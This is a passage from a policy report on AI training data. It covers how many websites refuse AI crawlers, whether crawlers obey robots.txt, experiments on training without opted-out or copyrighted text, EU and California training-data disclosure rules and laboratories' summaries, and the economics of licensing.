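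The study counted tokens as well as sites, which matters because a few thousand large sites supply a disproportionate share of the text. The share of tokens in the three corpora that came from domains fully refusing an AI crawler rose from about 1 percent in mid-2023 to between 5 and 7 percent by April 2024. Among the domains that contributed the most text, the share rose from under 3 percent to between 20 and 33 percent in a year, and for news sites in that group it reached nearly 45 percent.

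The audit counted a token as restricted if its site blocked at least one of several organisations, including OpenAI and the Internet Archive. Each developer was blocked from a smaller share of tokens than the audit's total. In the largest C4 domains, sites holding 25.9 percent of the tokens blocked OpenAI's crawlers, compared with 13.3 percent for Anthropic's and 4.1 percent for Meta's. Much of the text that owners withheld from OpenAI was still open to its rivals, probably because fewer owners had heard of their crawlers.

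Terms of service were stricter, with between 45 and 55 percent of tokens coming from sites whose terms limited how others could use the data. Crawlers rarely read these terms, although site owners may be able to enforce them in court.

### Counts since then

Recent counts range from under 1 percent of sites to nearly 80 percent, mainly because they cover different kinds of site. *Who sets the consent signal?* (Lawenda, 2026) covers 3.4 million mostly small sites in five European countries, crawled in October 2026. Mehri and colleagues read the files of 569 start-ups the same month. *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases* (Bouchaud and Ramaciotti, 2025) covers the million sites that Chrome users visit most. Thunderbit (2026), a company that sells web-scraping software, looked at the top 10,000 sites.

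| Sites | Date | Share refusing | Counted by |
|---|---|---|---|
| National webs of Germany, Hungary, Poland, Slovakia and the Czech Republic | October 2026 | 0.7% (Germany) to 3.8% (Czech Republic) opt out of AI training | Lawenda |
| Start-ups backed by the investor Y Combinator | October 2026 | 3.2% refuse a training crawler | Mehri and colleagues |
| Top million sites | August–September 2025 | 10.6% refuse GPTBot | Bouchaud and Ramaciotti |
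| Top 10,000 sites, where the file was readable | May 2026 | 20.3% refuse an AI crawler | Thunderbit |
| Top 1,000 sites | August–September 2025 | 25.2% refuse GPTBot | Bouchaud and Ramaciotti |

Popular sites block AI bots far more often than ordinary ones, but commercial counts for similarly popular sites can differ. Andrews (2026), in *Four in 10 sites block AI bots with robots.txt*, gives a figure for the world's top sites about twice Thunderbit's, perhaps because the two firms counted different rules.

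News sites refuse AI crawlers more often than other kinds of sites do. The marketing firm BuzzStream found that 79 of 100 leading British and American news sites blocked at least one training crawler, according to Search Engine Journal. Steinacker-Olsztyn, Gosain and Dao (2025) found that 60.0 percent of reputable news sites refused at least one AI crawler, compared with 9.1 percent of misinformation sites. A developer that obeys every refusal therefore loses a larger share of reputable news than of misinformation.

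That loss has had a visible but small effect on one public dataset. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti compared the 2020 and 2025 releases of FineWeb, a cleaned English collection drawn from Common Crawl. Outlets with a high rating for factual reporting supplied 0.46 percent of the tokens in the 2020 release and 0.26 percent in the 2025 release. But the general quality of the text did not fall. The share of FineWeb that an automatic grader judged educational rose from 8.3 percent before 2022 to 9.7 percent since.

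The figures are weaker evidence of creative campaigning than they seem, because an opt-out can reflect a software vendor's default setting rather than the site owner's position on copyright. In the Czech Republic, a single e-commerce platform, Shoptet, accounts for 78 percent of all opt-outs. Between August and September 2026 it added a line refusing AI training to its customers' shops by default. Without those shops, the Czech rate would drop from 3.8 to 0.8 percent. Lawenda found that vendors' default settings reached 60 to 95 percent of their customers' sites, while settings that owners had to switch on reached at most 2.1 percent.

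For news publishers the decision is more deliberate. Press Gazette reported that Harry Clarkson-Bennett of the Telegraph told BuzzStream that most publishers block AI crawlers because AI companies will not pay for the content their models train on. The coalitions make the same complaint, though publishers can reach it without them. *AI Bots and Robots.txt* (Calvano, 2025) describes how blocking increased rapidly when OpenAI published instructions for refusing GPTBot in August 2023.

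These counts probably miss many refusals. Common Crawl obeys robots.txt, so sites that refuse its crawler seldom appear in lists compiled from its archive. Lawenda checked this in Slovakia, whose registry publishes every domain name, and found that the list missed about a third of the opt-outs. Sites can also block crawlers with a firewall, which leaves no trace in robots.txt. SEOmator's *Monthly AI Crawler Report* (2026), which uses Cloudflare's data, reports that 23.8 percent of crawler requests received a deliberate refusal code in September 2026.

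### Whether crawlers obey

In 2024 most training crawlers from the large American companies obeyed robots.txt. *Somesite I Used To Crawl* (2024) recorded which crawlers visited websites set up for the study. Seven obeyed the file, including those of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Amazon and Common Crawl. Bytespider, the crawler of TikTok's owner, ByteDance, read the file and ignored it. Of 23 crawlers used by smaller AI assistants, 20 never fetched it.

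Compliance has since become harder to judge. TollBit's *State of the AI Bots* (2025) reported that 13.26 percent of AI requests bypassed robots.txt in the second quarter of 2025, up from 3.3 percent two quarters earlier. TollBit sells publishers a way to charge crawlers, so it benefits from alarm about them. Its figures for the first half of 2026 cover agents that fetch a page to answer a user's question. About 15 percent of those it identified reached pages that European sites had put off limits.

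OpenAI now warns in its documentation that robots.txt may not apply to its ChatGPT-User fetcher, because a person asked for the page. Perplexity takes the same view of its own fetcher, whereas Anthropic says that all its crawlers obey robots.txt. None of this shows that training crawlers have started to ignore the file. But Bouchaud and Ramaciotti note that if a company trains on its users' conversations, a page fetched for a user could enter the training data even if the site had blocked the training crawler.

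Blocking a company's crawler also does not stop the company from getting the text elsewhere. Rosenblat, O'Reilly and Strauss (2025), in *Beyond Public Access in LLM Pre-Training Data*, tested whether OpenAI's models recognised passages from 34 partly paywalled O'Reilly Media books. GPT-4o scored 82 percent on the paywalled text, where 50 percent is guesswork and 100 percent is perfect. Tim O'Reilly founded the publisher and has an interest in the result. The test also can't show how OpenAI got the text, which could have been through a pirate library or through users pasting passages into ChatGPT.

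### Copies made before the refusal

Blocking Common Crawl today does not remove a site's pages from the archives that Common Crawl published in 2019. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti sampled pages from FineWeb-Edu, the educational part of FineWeb, that came from the million most popular sites. More than 20 percent of the sampled tokens collected before 2024 came from pages that their sites had blocked Common Crawl from crawling by August 2025. Those pages remained in copies of the dataset that people had already downloaded.

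Text from a blocked website can still enter training data through other sites that republish it. In *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?*, Fan, Sabolčec and colleagues (2025) filtered the FineWeb-Edu dataset to remove all documents from sites that blocked an AI crawler in January 2025. The share of documents containing a 50-token match with a New York Times article fell by about a quarter, from 0.354 percent to 0.267 percent.

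Refusals to allow crawling affect new text far more than old text. A laboratory that began crawling in 2019 has an archive that a newcomer can't lawfully rebuild where opt-outs are legally binding, as in the EU. Neither laboratory has this year's reporting from sites that refuse its crawlers.

### Training without the opted-out text

Fan and colleagues then measured what a model loses without the opted-out sites. They trained one model with 1.5 billion parameters on the full FineWeb-Edu corpus and an identical one on a version that excluded those sites and had 8 percent fewer tokens. For a third model, they also removed 1,158 news publishers, whether or not the publishers had opted out. They trained each model on 100 billion tokens.

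| Training text | Tokens removed | Average score on ten general tests | Score on MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full corpus | None | 42.5 | 32.0 |
| Without opted-out sites | 8% | 42.8 | 32.0 |
| Without opted-out sites or any listed news publisher | About 12% | 42.6 | 31.8 |

The models trained without the blocked websites did as well as the one trained with them. Fan and colleagues think smaller sites and republished articles supplied most of the same facts. Gaps appeared only on questions about facts stored in tables and lists, and on questions designed to mislead.

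In a second experiment, researchers took a model already trained on 1.6 trillion tokens of permitted text and trained it on 100 billion more, either with or without documents from sites that had opted out. Only medicine showed a consistent difference. Including the medical documents raised the score from 61.4 to 63.0 on one set of biomedical questions and from 44.5 to 46.9 on a set covering health and science. Medical publishers were among the largest sites to opt out, and presumably fewer people copy their articles elsewhere.

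These results may not apply to frontier models. MMLU, a widely used exam covering 57 subjects, offers four answers to each question, so random guessing scores 25 percent. A model that scores 32 percent has learned so little of the material that losing some of it may not lower its score. All three models also trained on the same number of tokens, so the experiment tested a change in the mix of text but not a reduction in the amount. That made sense for small models, which use a fraction of the available text, but frontier developers may use nearly all the good text they can get.

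### Having less text

A formula from Google DeepMind gives a rough idea of what a smaller quantity would cost. Hoffmann and colleagues published it in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), after training more than 400 models of different sizes. It predicts a model's loss, a measure of how badly it guesses the next token, from the number of parameters N and the number of training tokens D:

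loss = 1.69 + 406.4 / N^0.34 + 410.7 / D^0.28

The first term is the error that remains at any scale. The table starts with a model of 405 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens, roughly the figures Meta gave for its largest Llama 3 model in 2024. It shows the effect of losing some of that text and how much larger the model would have to be to make up for it.

| Text lost | Tokens left | Predicted loss | Extra parameters to compensate | Extra computing |
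|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15 trillion | 1.820 | None | None |
| 8% | 13.8 trillion | 1.822 | 14% | 5% |
| 30% | 10.5 trillion | 1.829 | 87% | 31% |
| 87% | 2 trillion | 1.884 | No size is enough | Not applicable |

On this estimate, obeying the opt-outs of early 2025 would require a frontier developer to use about 5 percent more computing for a training run, a minor expense. Losing 30 percent of the text would be a serious expense, and the larger model needed to compensate would also cost more to run for every user. With only 2 trillion tokens, a larger model could not make up for the missing text.

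The formula is crude. Hoffmann and colleagues fitted it to models much smaller than this one, and it counts a page from a medical journal the same as a page of shop listings. It also assumes that the model trains on each text only once. This makes the last row too pessimistic, because Muennighoff and colleagues found in 2023 that training on the same text up to about four times was nearly as good as using new text. The middle rows may be too optimistic if the text that owners withhold is better than average, as the figures for news and medicine suggest.

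### Openly licensed text only

The Common Pile goes much further than obeying opt-outs. It contains only work in the public domain or under an open licence, which excludes nearly everything under ordinary copyright. *The Common Pile v0.1* (2025) describes the 8-terabyte dataset and two models trained on it, called Comma. Each has 7 billion parameters; one was trained on a trillion tokens and the other on 2 trillion. The paper reports that they performed comparably to models trained on the same amount of unlicensed text. The main comparisons were with Meta's Llama 1 and Llama 2 models of the same size, both from 2023.

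This is strong evidence that a competent small model needs no unlicensed text, but it does not show that a frontier model could do without it. At about four bytes per token, 8 terabytes is about 2 trillion tokens before filtering, the amount in the last row of the table above. The open corpus matches unlicensed text at a scale where both are plentiful. Above that scale the open text runs out, and a developer would have to repeat it, generate more or buy licences. *The Common Pile v0.1* does express some hope for larger open collections.

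### Books and newspapers in Norwegian

A Norwegian experiment comes closest to testing how much the work of the coalitions' own members contributes to AI models. In late 2023, organisations representing Norway's publishers wrote to the government to demand compensation if AI developers used their material. The Mímir project, which included the National Library, then trained Norwegian models, most with 7 billion parameters, with and without such works. *The Impact of Copyrighted Material on Large Language Models* (2024) reports that adding books and newspapers tended to improve performance on a range of language tasks, while adding fiction seemed to worsen it.

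The finding about fiction probably reflects the tests, which covered skills such as answering questions and summarising. A test of dialogue or storytelling might have given a different result. The benefit from books and newspapers is easier to explain. Norwegian has about five million speakers and far less web text than English, so there are fewer free substitutes for edited prose. Fan and colleagues found that English news was easy to replace, but the same refusal by publishers in a small language would do more damage to a model trained for that language. Norwegian publishers therefore have more bargaining power over a Norwegian model than their size would suggest. They have little over a frontier model, which is trained mostly on English.

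### What models gain from pirated books

Jia and Nagaraj (2025), in *Cloze Encounters*, tested existing commercial models (GPT, Claude, Llama and Gemini) rather than training their own. They used 12,916 books, some of which were in Books3, the collection of pirated books inside the Pile. They gave each model a passage with a character's name missing and asked it to supply the name. A model trained on the book is much more likely to get the name right.

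Books in Books3 might differ from other books in ways that also make them easier to guess. Jia and Nagaraj therefore relied on the collection covering some publication years much better than others, which should be unrelated to how memorable a book is. They found that inclusion improved the models' accuracy, by roughly 21 to 23 percent for some of them. The effect was stronger for less popular books. A model can learn the characters of a bestseller from reviews, summaries and fan sites, but for an obscure novel it may depend on the text itself.

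In *Piracy, Proxies, and Performance*, the law professor Matthew Sag called the headline figure an artefact of the method and of a very narrow definition of performance. The second objection is more damaging on the question of how books affect capability. A model's ability to remember who speaks in chapter nine of a novel is evidence that it trained on the novel, but gives very little evidence of whether the novel made it better at law, programming or even writing. The study is therefore more useful to a plaintiff trying to prove copying than to a developer deciding whether the copying was worth the risk.

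Anthropic bought print books in bulk, which suggests that it valued them for more than recall. Books offer long, edited, coherent text, which is scarce on the web. None of the benchmarks in these experiments tests how well a model handles a long argument or writes a readable chapter, so the experiments could miss the benefit Anthropic was paying for.

### Synthetic data and training on tasks

Developers can improve models in two ways that need little new human writing. One is to use synthetic data, which is model-generated training text. Microsoft trained phi-4, a 14-billion-parameter model released in December 2024, largely on exercises, explanations and rewritten passages that other models had generated. It scored about 80 percent on a set of competition mathematics problems, compared with 75 percent for OpenAI's much larger GPT-4o. But on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, phi-4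 got 3 percent right and GPT-4o got 39 percent.

The other is reinforcement learning on tasks. A model attempts a problem many times, a program checks each answer, and training makes the successful approaches more likely. In January 2025 the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek described R1-Zero, a model it trained this way without showing it any human solutions. Its score on a difficult American mathematics competition rose from about 16 percent to more than 70 percent. Training on novels or newspaper articles, however many, would probably not have produced that gain.

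Training through practice on tasks suits mathematics and programming because a computer can check the answers, and progress in both fields has been very fast since 2025. If laboratories now get most of their improvement in such fields from this practice, withheld articles and books matter less to each new model than they did to GPT-3, which learned almost entirely from predicting human text. Laboratories do not publish how much each kind of training contributes to a model's improvement, so this is an inference from the few models whose makers have explained their methods.

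Neither technique removes the need for human writing. R1-Zero started from a model already trained on nearly 15 trillion tokens, mostly from the web. The models that generate synthetic text also learned from human text, so a developer that trains on their output still depends indirectly on the copying of human work. Phi-4's poor results on factual questions suggest another limit. A small model can learn to reason from generated exercises, but it can't answer a question about an obscure event unless its training data covered the event or it can look the event up. For recent events, looking up the answer is usually better.

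### How much capability the restrictions cost

The refusals of recent years have probably had almost no effect on the general ability of frontier models. The direct experiment found no loss from obeying them, the formula suggests that developers would need around 5 percent more computing at frontier scale to make up for them, and laboratories that started early kept their old copies. The 5 percent estimate applies to a developer that obeys every refusal, including those aimed at other companies' crawlers, so a developer whose own crawler faces fewer blocks would need less extra computing.

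The loss in performance is more noticeable in particular areas. A model trained without opted-out data is likely to be somewhat weaker on medicine, obscure books and languages with little free text. The measured gap in medicine was 1.6 to 2.4 points for a very small model. Frontier models score far higher on medical tests, and their developers can afford to license text from a few large medical publishers, which would be much cheaper than licensing the whole web.

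Blocking would become a serious constraint if it spread from a tenth of the text to a third or more, and if developers also had to delete the text they already hold. Cloudflare's new default increases blocking because it applies without any decision by the site owner and stops crawlers that would ignore robots.txt, but it covers only pages with advertising on new domains. Nobody appears to have published a token count for 2026 like Longpre and colleagues' count for 2024, so it is unclear how close the web is to that level of blocking.

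## What laboratories disclose about their training data

Outsiders can't tell whether a laboratory has honoured opt-outs or dropped a pirated dataset unless it reveals what it trained on. Article 53 of the EU's AI Act and California's AB 2013, in force since 1 January 2026, require developers to publish information about their training data. Creative groups lobbied for the EU requirement. The leading laboratories have published documents under these laws, but authors can rarely tell from them whether a developer copied a particular book.

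### What the two laws require

The EU template is meant to help copyright holders and others exercise their rights, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. Developers use it to report the size of their training data in one of three bands, the highest of which starts at 10 trillion tokens for text. They also describe the public and private datasets, crawled pages, user data and synthetic data they used, and explain how they respected opt-outs and removed illegal content.

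In California, developers write their own "high-level summary" of their training data, covering twelve topics. These include the sources or owners of the datasets, whether any of the data is under copyright, whether the developer bought or licensed it, and when it was collected. The Volokh Conspiracy's *California AI Model Training Disclosure Law Likely Doesn't Violate First Amendment* (2026) reproduces the list from a court order.

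| | EU template | California's AB 2013 |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | General-purpose models put on the EU market since August 2025; older ones from August 2027 | Generative systems offered to Californians and released since January 2022, including free ones |
| Websites crawled | The top 10 percent of domains, or fewer for small firms | No list of domains |
| Exemptions | None for open-weight models | Systems solely for security and integrity or for operating aircraft, and defence systems available only to federal bodies |
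| Penalty | Up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | None of its own |

According to Popular AI's *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (2026), California would probably enforce AB 2013 through its Unfair Competition Law. That law allows civil penalties of up to $2,500 per violation, so the fines would be trivial for a frontier developer unless a court found a very large number of violations.

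xAI sued to block AB 2013 days before it took effect. It argued that datasets are trade secrets "valuable precisely because they are not public", as Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025) reported, and that the state was taking its property and compelling it to speak. Judge Jesus Bernal refused a preliminary injunction on 4 March 2026. He thought the disclosures were probably commercial speech, which the state may regulate more freely, and that customers could reasonably want to know, for example, whether a model had trained on medical data. He still saw a "distinct possibility" that xAI would win in the end.

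In *xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)*, Sokhansanj (2026) points out that OpenAI and Anthropic had already posted general disclosures without apparent difficulty. If the state accepts such disclosures, xAI will struggle to show that compliance would reveal valuable trade secrets. An appeals court heard the case on 18 November, and a judge asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information ends. The court had not ruled by 28 November, and the law remains in force.

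### What the laboratories published

The EU duty to publish summaries of training data was slow to take effect. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) found no summaries from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Mistral or xAI in a January 2026 search. By 7 August, five days after the Commission gained the power to fine developers, the same research group had found 39 summaries across all developers. It had found 80 by early December, according to AI Accountability Lab's *GPAI Training Transparency*, which also cites a press report that the AI Office is investigating compliance.

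Google put Gemini 3 Pro on the EU market in November 2025, but its training data summary is dated July 2026, which suggests that the duty to publish one did not delay the release. OpenAI dated its summary for GPT-6 Astra one day before the model's EU release.

Blankvoort and colleagues score each summary on 242 items. An evaluator gives each item 0, 0.5 or 1, weights it by importance, and combines the results into grades for transparency (how clear and complete the information is) and usefulness (whether anyone could act on it).

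| Developer and model | What the developer disclosed | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra | Common Crawl, its own crawler, and conversations from products such as ChatGPT | C+ | D+ |
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 5 | Common Crawl is the only dataset named | C | D+ |
| Google, Gemini 3 Pro | No dataset named, only sectors such as education and law | C+ | C |
| Meta, Muse Spark | More than 10 trillion tokens of text; some data from users | C | D+ |
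| xAI, Grok 4.5 | More than 10 trillion tokens of text | C | C |
| Swiss AI Initiative, Apertus (open-weight) | Every field completed; no user data | A | A+ |

The Lab's grades depend partly on judgement. It treats optional fields as compulsory, so a developer can lose marks without breaking the law. Its list of 46 models with missing summaries is also open to dispute. It includes Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, which Google says in its *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026) belongs to the family that the Gemini 3 Pro document covers.

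Developers that publish a model's weights do not always describe its training data. DeepSeek released its V4 model openly but got D+ on both measures, and the summary for Google's open-weight Gemma 4 is nearly the same as the one for Gemini. The developers that get high grades have little to hide. Apertus's developers obeyed opt-outs, and Bria, which makes image generators, trained only on licensed data, about which the template requires fairly little information.

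Even a complete form gives only a rough picture of the training data. Maynard, a blogger who collects the filings, notes in *What the EU AI Act's Training-Data Summaries Do and Don't Reveal* that a small open model with 3 billion parameters falls into the same size band as Gemini 3 Pro. Developers tick the same box whether licensed data made up nearly all of the training set or a tiny part, and no outside body checks their answers.

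### One summary, line by line

OpenAI's seven-page *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) would not be equally useful to a newspaper and a novelist trying to find out whether OpenAI had used their work.

| Line in the form | OpenAI's answer | What a newspaper learns | What a novelist learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large public datasets | Text from Common Crawl, with no dates | It can search Common Crawl's index for its own pages, but not tell which archives OpenAI used | Little, unless the book's text is on the open web |
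| Licensed data | Neither yes nor no; "Other" | Not whether OpenAI paid a rival for training | Not whether OpenAI bought any books |
| Other private datasets | Yes, none named | Nothing | Nothing, so a book collection is possible |
| Crawler | GPTBot, which obeys robots.txt | It can check its server logs and block the crawler | Little, since few novelists control the sites that carry their work |
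| Period of collection | About March 2013 to May 2026 | Some of the data is older than any way of refusing GPTBot | The same |
| Most relevant domains | Types of site, such as "document-hosting and sharing services" | Not whether its own site is among them | A hint, because people upload books to such services |
| Pirate sites | Filtered, with a US government list of piracy sites as "a signal" | Little | Some protection from now on, but no list of what OpenAI removed |
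| User data | Yes, from products such as ChatGPT and Codex | Articles that users paste in could reach the training data | The same for pasted chapters |

The line about domains matters most to copyright owners, because the Commission designed it to contain web addresses. OpenAI and Google gave categories instead. In August, the AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) reported that no developer had named the sites it crawled. It gave the example of Reddit, which is suing Anthropic for allegedly scraping its users' comments. Anthropic's summaries contain no information about scraped domains, so Reddit could not have used them to support its case.

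OpenAI's answer on licences is puzzling because the company has two dozen public deals. It said that its partnerships may include rights to display content or access to private archives, and that it does not pursue them "solely for access to publicly available data". The wording may be deliberate, like Google's description of its publisher deals as partnerships rather than licences.

The European date of March 2013 is more than two years before OpenAI was founded, so some of these pages must come from somebody else's crawl. OpenAI wrote in its *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111* that it began collecting data in about 2018. The dates could both be right if the European one refers to when the pages were first archived. The California summary covers all of OpenAI's systems in a few short paragraphs, and its only statement on copyright is that the data may include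 protected work. The law firm Goodwin (2026) described Anthropic's summary as more structured and expected other developers to copy these early examples.

### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, led by researchers at Stanford, is the longest-running independent audit. The researchers score each company on 100 yes-or-no indicators, about a third of which concern the resources used to build a model, such as data, labour and computing power. In 2023 they searched for public information themselves and let companies contest the results. In 2024 they asked companies to submit reports, which prompted many to disclose information they had not published before. In 2025 they compiled reports for companies that did not submit one.

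| Edition | Companies | Average score out of 100 | Results on data |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10 | 37 | Companies met 20 percent of the data indicators |
| May 2024 | 14 | 58 | Copyright status and access to data remained obscure |
| December 2025 | 13 | 40 | Training data among the most opaque subjects |

The fall in 2025 is partly due to changes to the test. The researchers replaced many indicators with more demanding ones and added companies such as xAI, which scored 14. But Meta's score fell from 60 in 2024 to 31 after it released its Llama 4 models without a technical report. IBM scored 95, so a developer can meet nearly all the indicators, although IBM does not compete for the most capable model.

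One of the new indicators gives a developer a point for disclosing which of seven methods it uses to acquire data, including crawling, licensing and collecting data from its own users. Google replied that it used "most of these industry methods" and scored zero, according to Stanford CRFM's *Google Transparency Report*. xAI provided no information and also scored zero. Anthropic earned the point because it had described its crawler, its contractors and its use of data from consenting users. The 2025 scores predate the first EU summaries from the largest laboratories, so they can't show whether the law has improved disclosure.

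### Whether lawsuits made laboratories secretive

Critics of copyright litigation can argue that it has reduced transparency, because a developer that lists its datasets gives plaintiffs evidence. Meta's paper on the first Llama model, published in February 2023, listed Books3, a collection of pirated books, among its training data. Richard Kadrey and two other authors cited the paper when they sued Meta that July. Eleven days later, Meta released Llama 2 and described its training data only as a new mix of publicly available sources.

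The other laboratories had stopped sooner.

| Developer | Last detailed account of its training mix | First major model without one | First copyright suit over its language models |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-3 paper, May 2020 | GPT-4, March 2023 | June 2023 |
| Google | PaLM paper, April 2022 | PaLM 2, May 2023 | July 2023 |
| Anthropic | Research paper, December 2021 | Claude, March 2023 | October 2023 |
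| Meta | Llama paper, February 2023 | Llama 2, July 2023 | July 2023 |

Laboratories could already expect lawsuits over training data when OpenAI released GPT-4. Programmers had sued OpenAI in November 2022 over a coding assistant, and artists and Getty Images had sued Stability AI early in 2023. OpenAI said it withheld details of GPT-4 because of competition and safety. Ilya Sutskever, then its chief scientist, told The Verge that competition mattered more, and he did not reply when asked whether the data included pirated material.

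Commercial rivalry explains more of the evidence than the threat of copyright lawsuits does. OpenAI also withheld GPT-4's size and the hardware it used, which no copyright owner could sue over, and the 2025 index found companies roughly as secretive about computing power as about data. Average scores on the index rose between 2023 and 2024, while the lawsuits were multiplying. DeepSeek has faced far less American copyright litigation than OpenAI but has a worse summary of its training data.

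Fear of lawsuits probably explains laboratories' silence about books in particular. Internal Meta documents that a court unsealed in 2025 showed that employees planned not to reveal that the company had trained on Library Genesis, a shadow library. This is direct evidence that legal risk suppressed disclosure. The lawsuits therefore seem to have reinforced a secrecy that competition had already caused, and to have given Meta a stronger reason to adopt it.

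### What the courts brought out

Lawsuits have also revealed more about training data than either disclosure law has. The same unsealed documents showed that Meta's staff referred the decision on using Library Genesis to Mark Zuckerberg, and that the company downloaded more than 80 terabytes from shadow libraries. The Bartz case made public Anthropic's seven million pirated books and its scanning operation. In the GPT-3 paper, OpenAI named two datasets, Books1 and Books2, without saying what was in them. The Authors Guild's lawsuit revealed that OpenAI had deleted both, and the authors' lawyers believed they had contained more than 100,000 published books.

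The Bartz settlement gave authors a searchable list of the works it covers. This is the closest any frontier laboratory has come to the itemised list that Kidron's supporters and the European Parliament wanted, although it shows which works Anthropic downloaded, not which it trained on.

Disclosure in lawsuits is detailed but reaches few people. In 2024, OpenAI let authors' lawyers inspect its training data, but only in a secure room on a computer without internet access. Confidentiality orders stop lawyers from sharing most of what they find, so copyright owners who can't afford to sue learn only what a judge quotes or unseals.

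### Disclosure for judging dangerous models

A novelist trying to prove copying needs titles, web addresses and dates, which are mostly different from the information that helps a researcher judge whether a model is dangerous. The researcher would want to know whether the developer removed laboratory methods for handling viruses or code for breaking into computers, and how the finished model performed on tests of those skills. Neither AB 2013 nor the EU template requires developers to disclose this. The template has a field for the removal of illegal content, but that doesn't cover published virology papers, which are legal.

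The interests of copyright holders and AI researchers overlap in places. AI researchers who filed a brief supporting California argued that undisclosed data can conceal "benchmark contamination" as well as copyrighted material, according to MLex's *AI researchers urge US appeals court to uphold California AI transparency Law* (2026). Contamination means that a model saw the test questions during training, which makes its scores unreliable, including on safety tests. OpenAI's list of the models that generated synthetic data for GPT-6 Astra could help a researcher trace a flaw from one model to the next, though it is of no use to a newspaper. A list of datasets without their contents or dates is of limited use to either group.

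Some states separately require safety reports, and California's version lets developers redact trade secrets, which AB 2013 does not expressly allow. Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* reports that legal experts worry a broad ruling on compelled speech in xAI's appeal would undo other AI transparency laws. xAI's challenge to a training data rule could therefore lead to the loss of some disclosure laws that safety advocates support.

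## Who gains and who loses when training data must be licensed

The largest laboratories could afford to license far more of their training data than they do now. But a general licensing requirement would also apply to start-ups and universities, and users would bear some of the cost. Thirteen European countries, led by Germany, want the EU to oblige AI companies to pay creators, according to Satellifacts' *UE / Droit d'auteur : mobilisation de plusieurs pays* (2026). Opponents expect such rules to protect the biggest American firms and drive training abroad, while supporters expect that if companies can use work for free, there will be less new work to train on.

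### Whether licensing protects the largest developers

In its filing in the OpenAI litigation, the US Justice Department argued that only the largest technology companies might have enough capital to pay for licences. Those companies would then hold "an oligopoly on LLM training", and the fees would subsidise established media, as Albanese reported. Mike Masnick, who runs the technology blog Techdirt, distrusts the department but agrees with its argument. In *The DOJ's AI Fair Use Brief Is Correct* (2026), he argues that a ruling against fair use would entrench the big AI companies that supporters of such a ruling hope to punish.

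*The copyright trap* (Guinea, Pandya and Sharma, 2026), a policy brief for the think tank ECIPE, makes the European case. In a summary for the Washington think tank CEPA, Guinea writes that large companies have in-house lawyers to deal with millions of separate opt-outs, while start-ups such as Mistral and PhariaAI depend on the EU's text and data mining exception.

A worked example shows when the argument holds. Licensing the books in the Bartz settlement at HarperCollins's price would cost roughly $800 million a year. The table compares the burden on OpenAI, given its 2025 revenue, with the burden on three hypothetical developers. It then does the same for a 6 percent royalty, which would cost OpenAI about the same amount.

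| Developer | Annual revenue | Fixed bill of $800 million, as a share of revenue | Royalty of 6 percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2025 | $13.07 billion | 6% | $784 million |
| Mid-sized developer | $500 million | 160% | $30 million |
| Start-up | $20 million | 4,000% | $1.2 million |
| Open-weight project without sales | Nothing | No revenue to pay from | Nothing |

The fixed bill would leave only the largest company in business, while the royalty would take the same share from every company. The Justice Department's conclusion therefore depends on how developers pay. The example also exaggerates the start-up's problem, because a small company rarely needs half a million books. At the same price, 2,000 specialist works would cost it $3.3 million a year, or 17 percent of its revenue, which would hurt but might not put it out of business. A royalty would still leave some fixed costs, since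 even a tiny firm would need someone to keep records and negotiate.

Most licences with a known price are annual sums negotiated with large owners, so the current market looks more like the fixed bill. A ruling against OpenAI would probably extend that market, because it would leave companies to negotiate licences. A legislature could choose a royalty instead, as India's committee proposed, so the Justice Department's warning is more persuasive against a court ruling than against a statute.

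Mistral is an awkward example for Guinea because it has itself called for a content levy. It raised a record €3 billion in September, according to Euronews' *Mistral AI lève un montant record de 3 milliards d'euros* (2026), and the fixed bill would equal roughly a quarter of that each year. Guinea's other example, in Encompass, is a start-up that adapts a model to help airlines save fuel. It would mostly need flight and maintenance records. The original developer would owe the fees for the underlying model, which would affect the start-up only through the price it pays to use that model.

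The cost of computing already keeps most companies from developing frontier models. *The economics of copyright and AI* (Peukert, 2025), an analysis for the European Parliament, cites estimates that hardware makes up 47 to 65 percent of the cost of developing a leading model, staff 29 to 49 percent and energy 2 to 6 percent. Licensing would matter more to companies that train smaller models, because computing is less of an obstacle for them.

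### What strict rules might cost the wider economy

Guinea's best-known figure comes from comparing the EU's creative industries with five sectors that might use AI. The creative industries produced €202 billion of value added in 2023. Information technology, finance, cars, pharmaceuticals and chemicals together produced more than nine times as much, or at least €1.8 trillion. A 1 percent fall in those five sectors' value added would be about €18 billion, or 9 percent of what the creative industries produced.

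The arithmetic is right, but it doesn't show whether copyright rules would cause a 1 percent fall. In the CEPA article, Guinea attributes the hypothetical fall to "poor AI adoption", which could have many causes. European manufacturers can also use models trained in the United States, so a strict European training rule would hurt them mainly if developers withheld those models or offered worse ones. By the same arithmetic, a 20 percent fall in creative output would cost as much as a 2.2 percent fall in the five sectors.

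Larger forecasts come from studies that technology companies paid for. Thelle, Tranholm-Mikkelsen and Andersen (2026), in *The TDM equation*, estimate that restricting the commercial exception would put €600 billion a year at risk in the EU. Google and the trade body CCIA Europe commissioned the study. Its total has four parts:

- €175 billion from a one-year delay in adopting AI, which the study assumes rather than estimates
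- €275 billion from less powerful models
- €90 billion from less productive research
- €60 billion from AI development that Europe would lose

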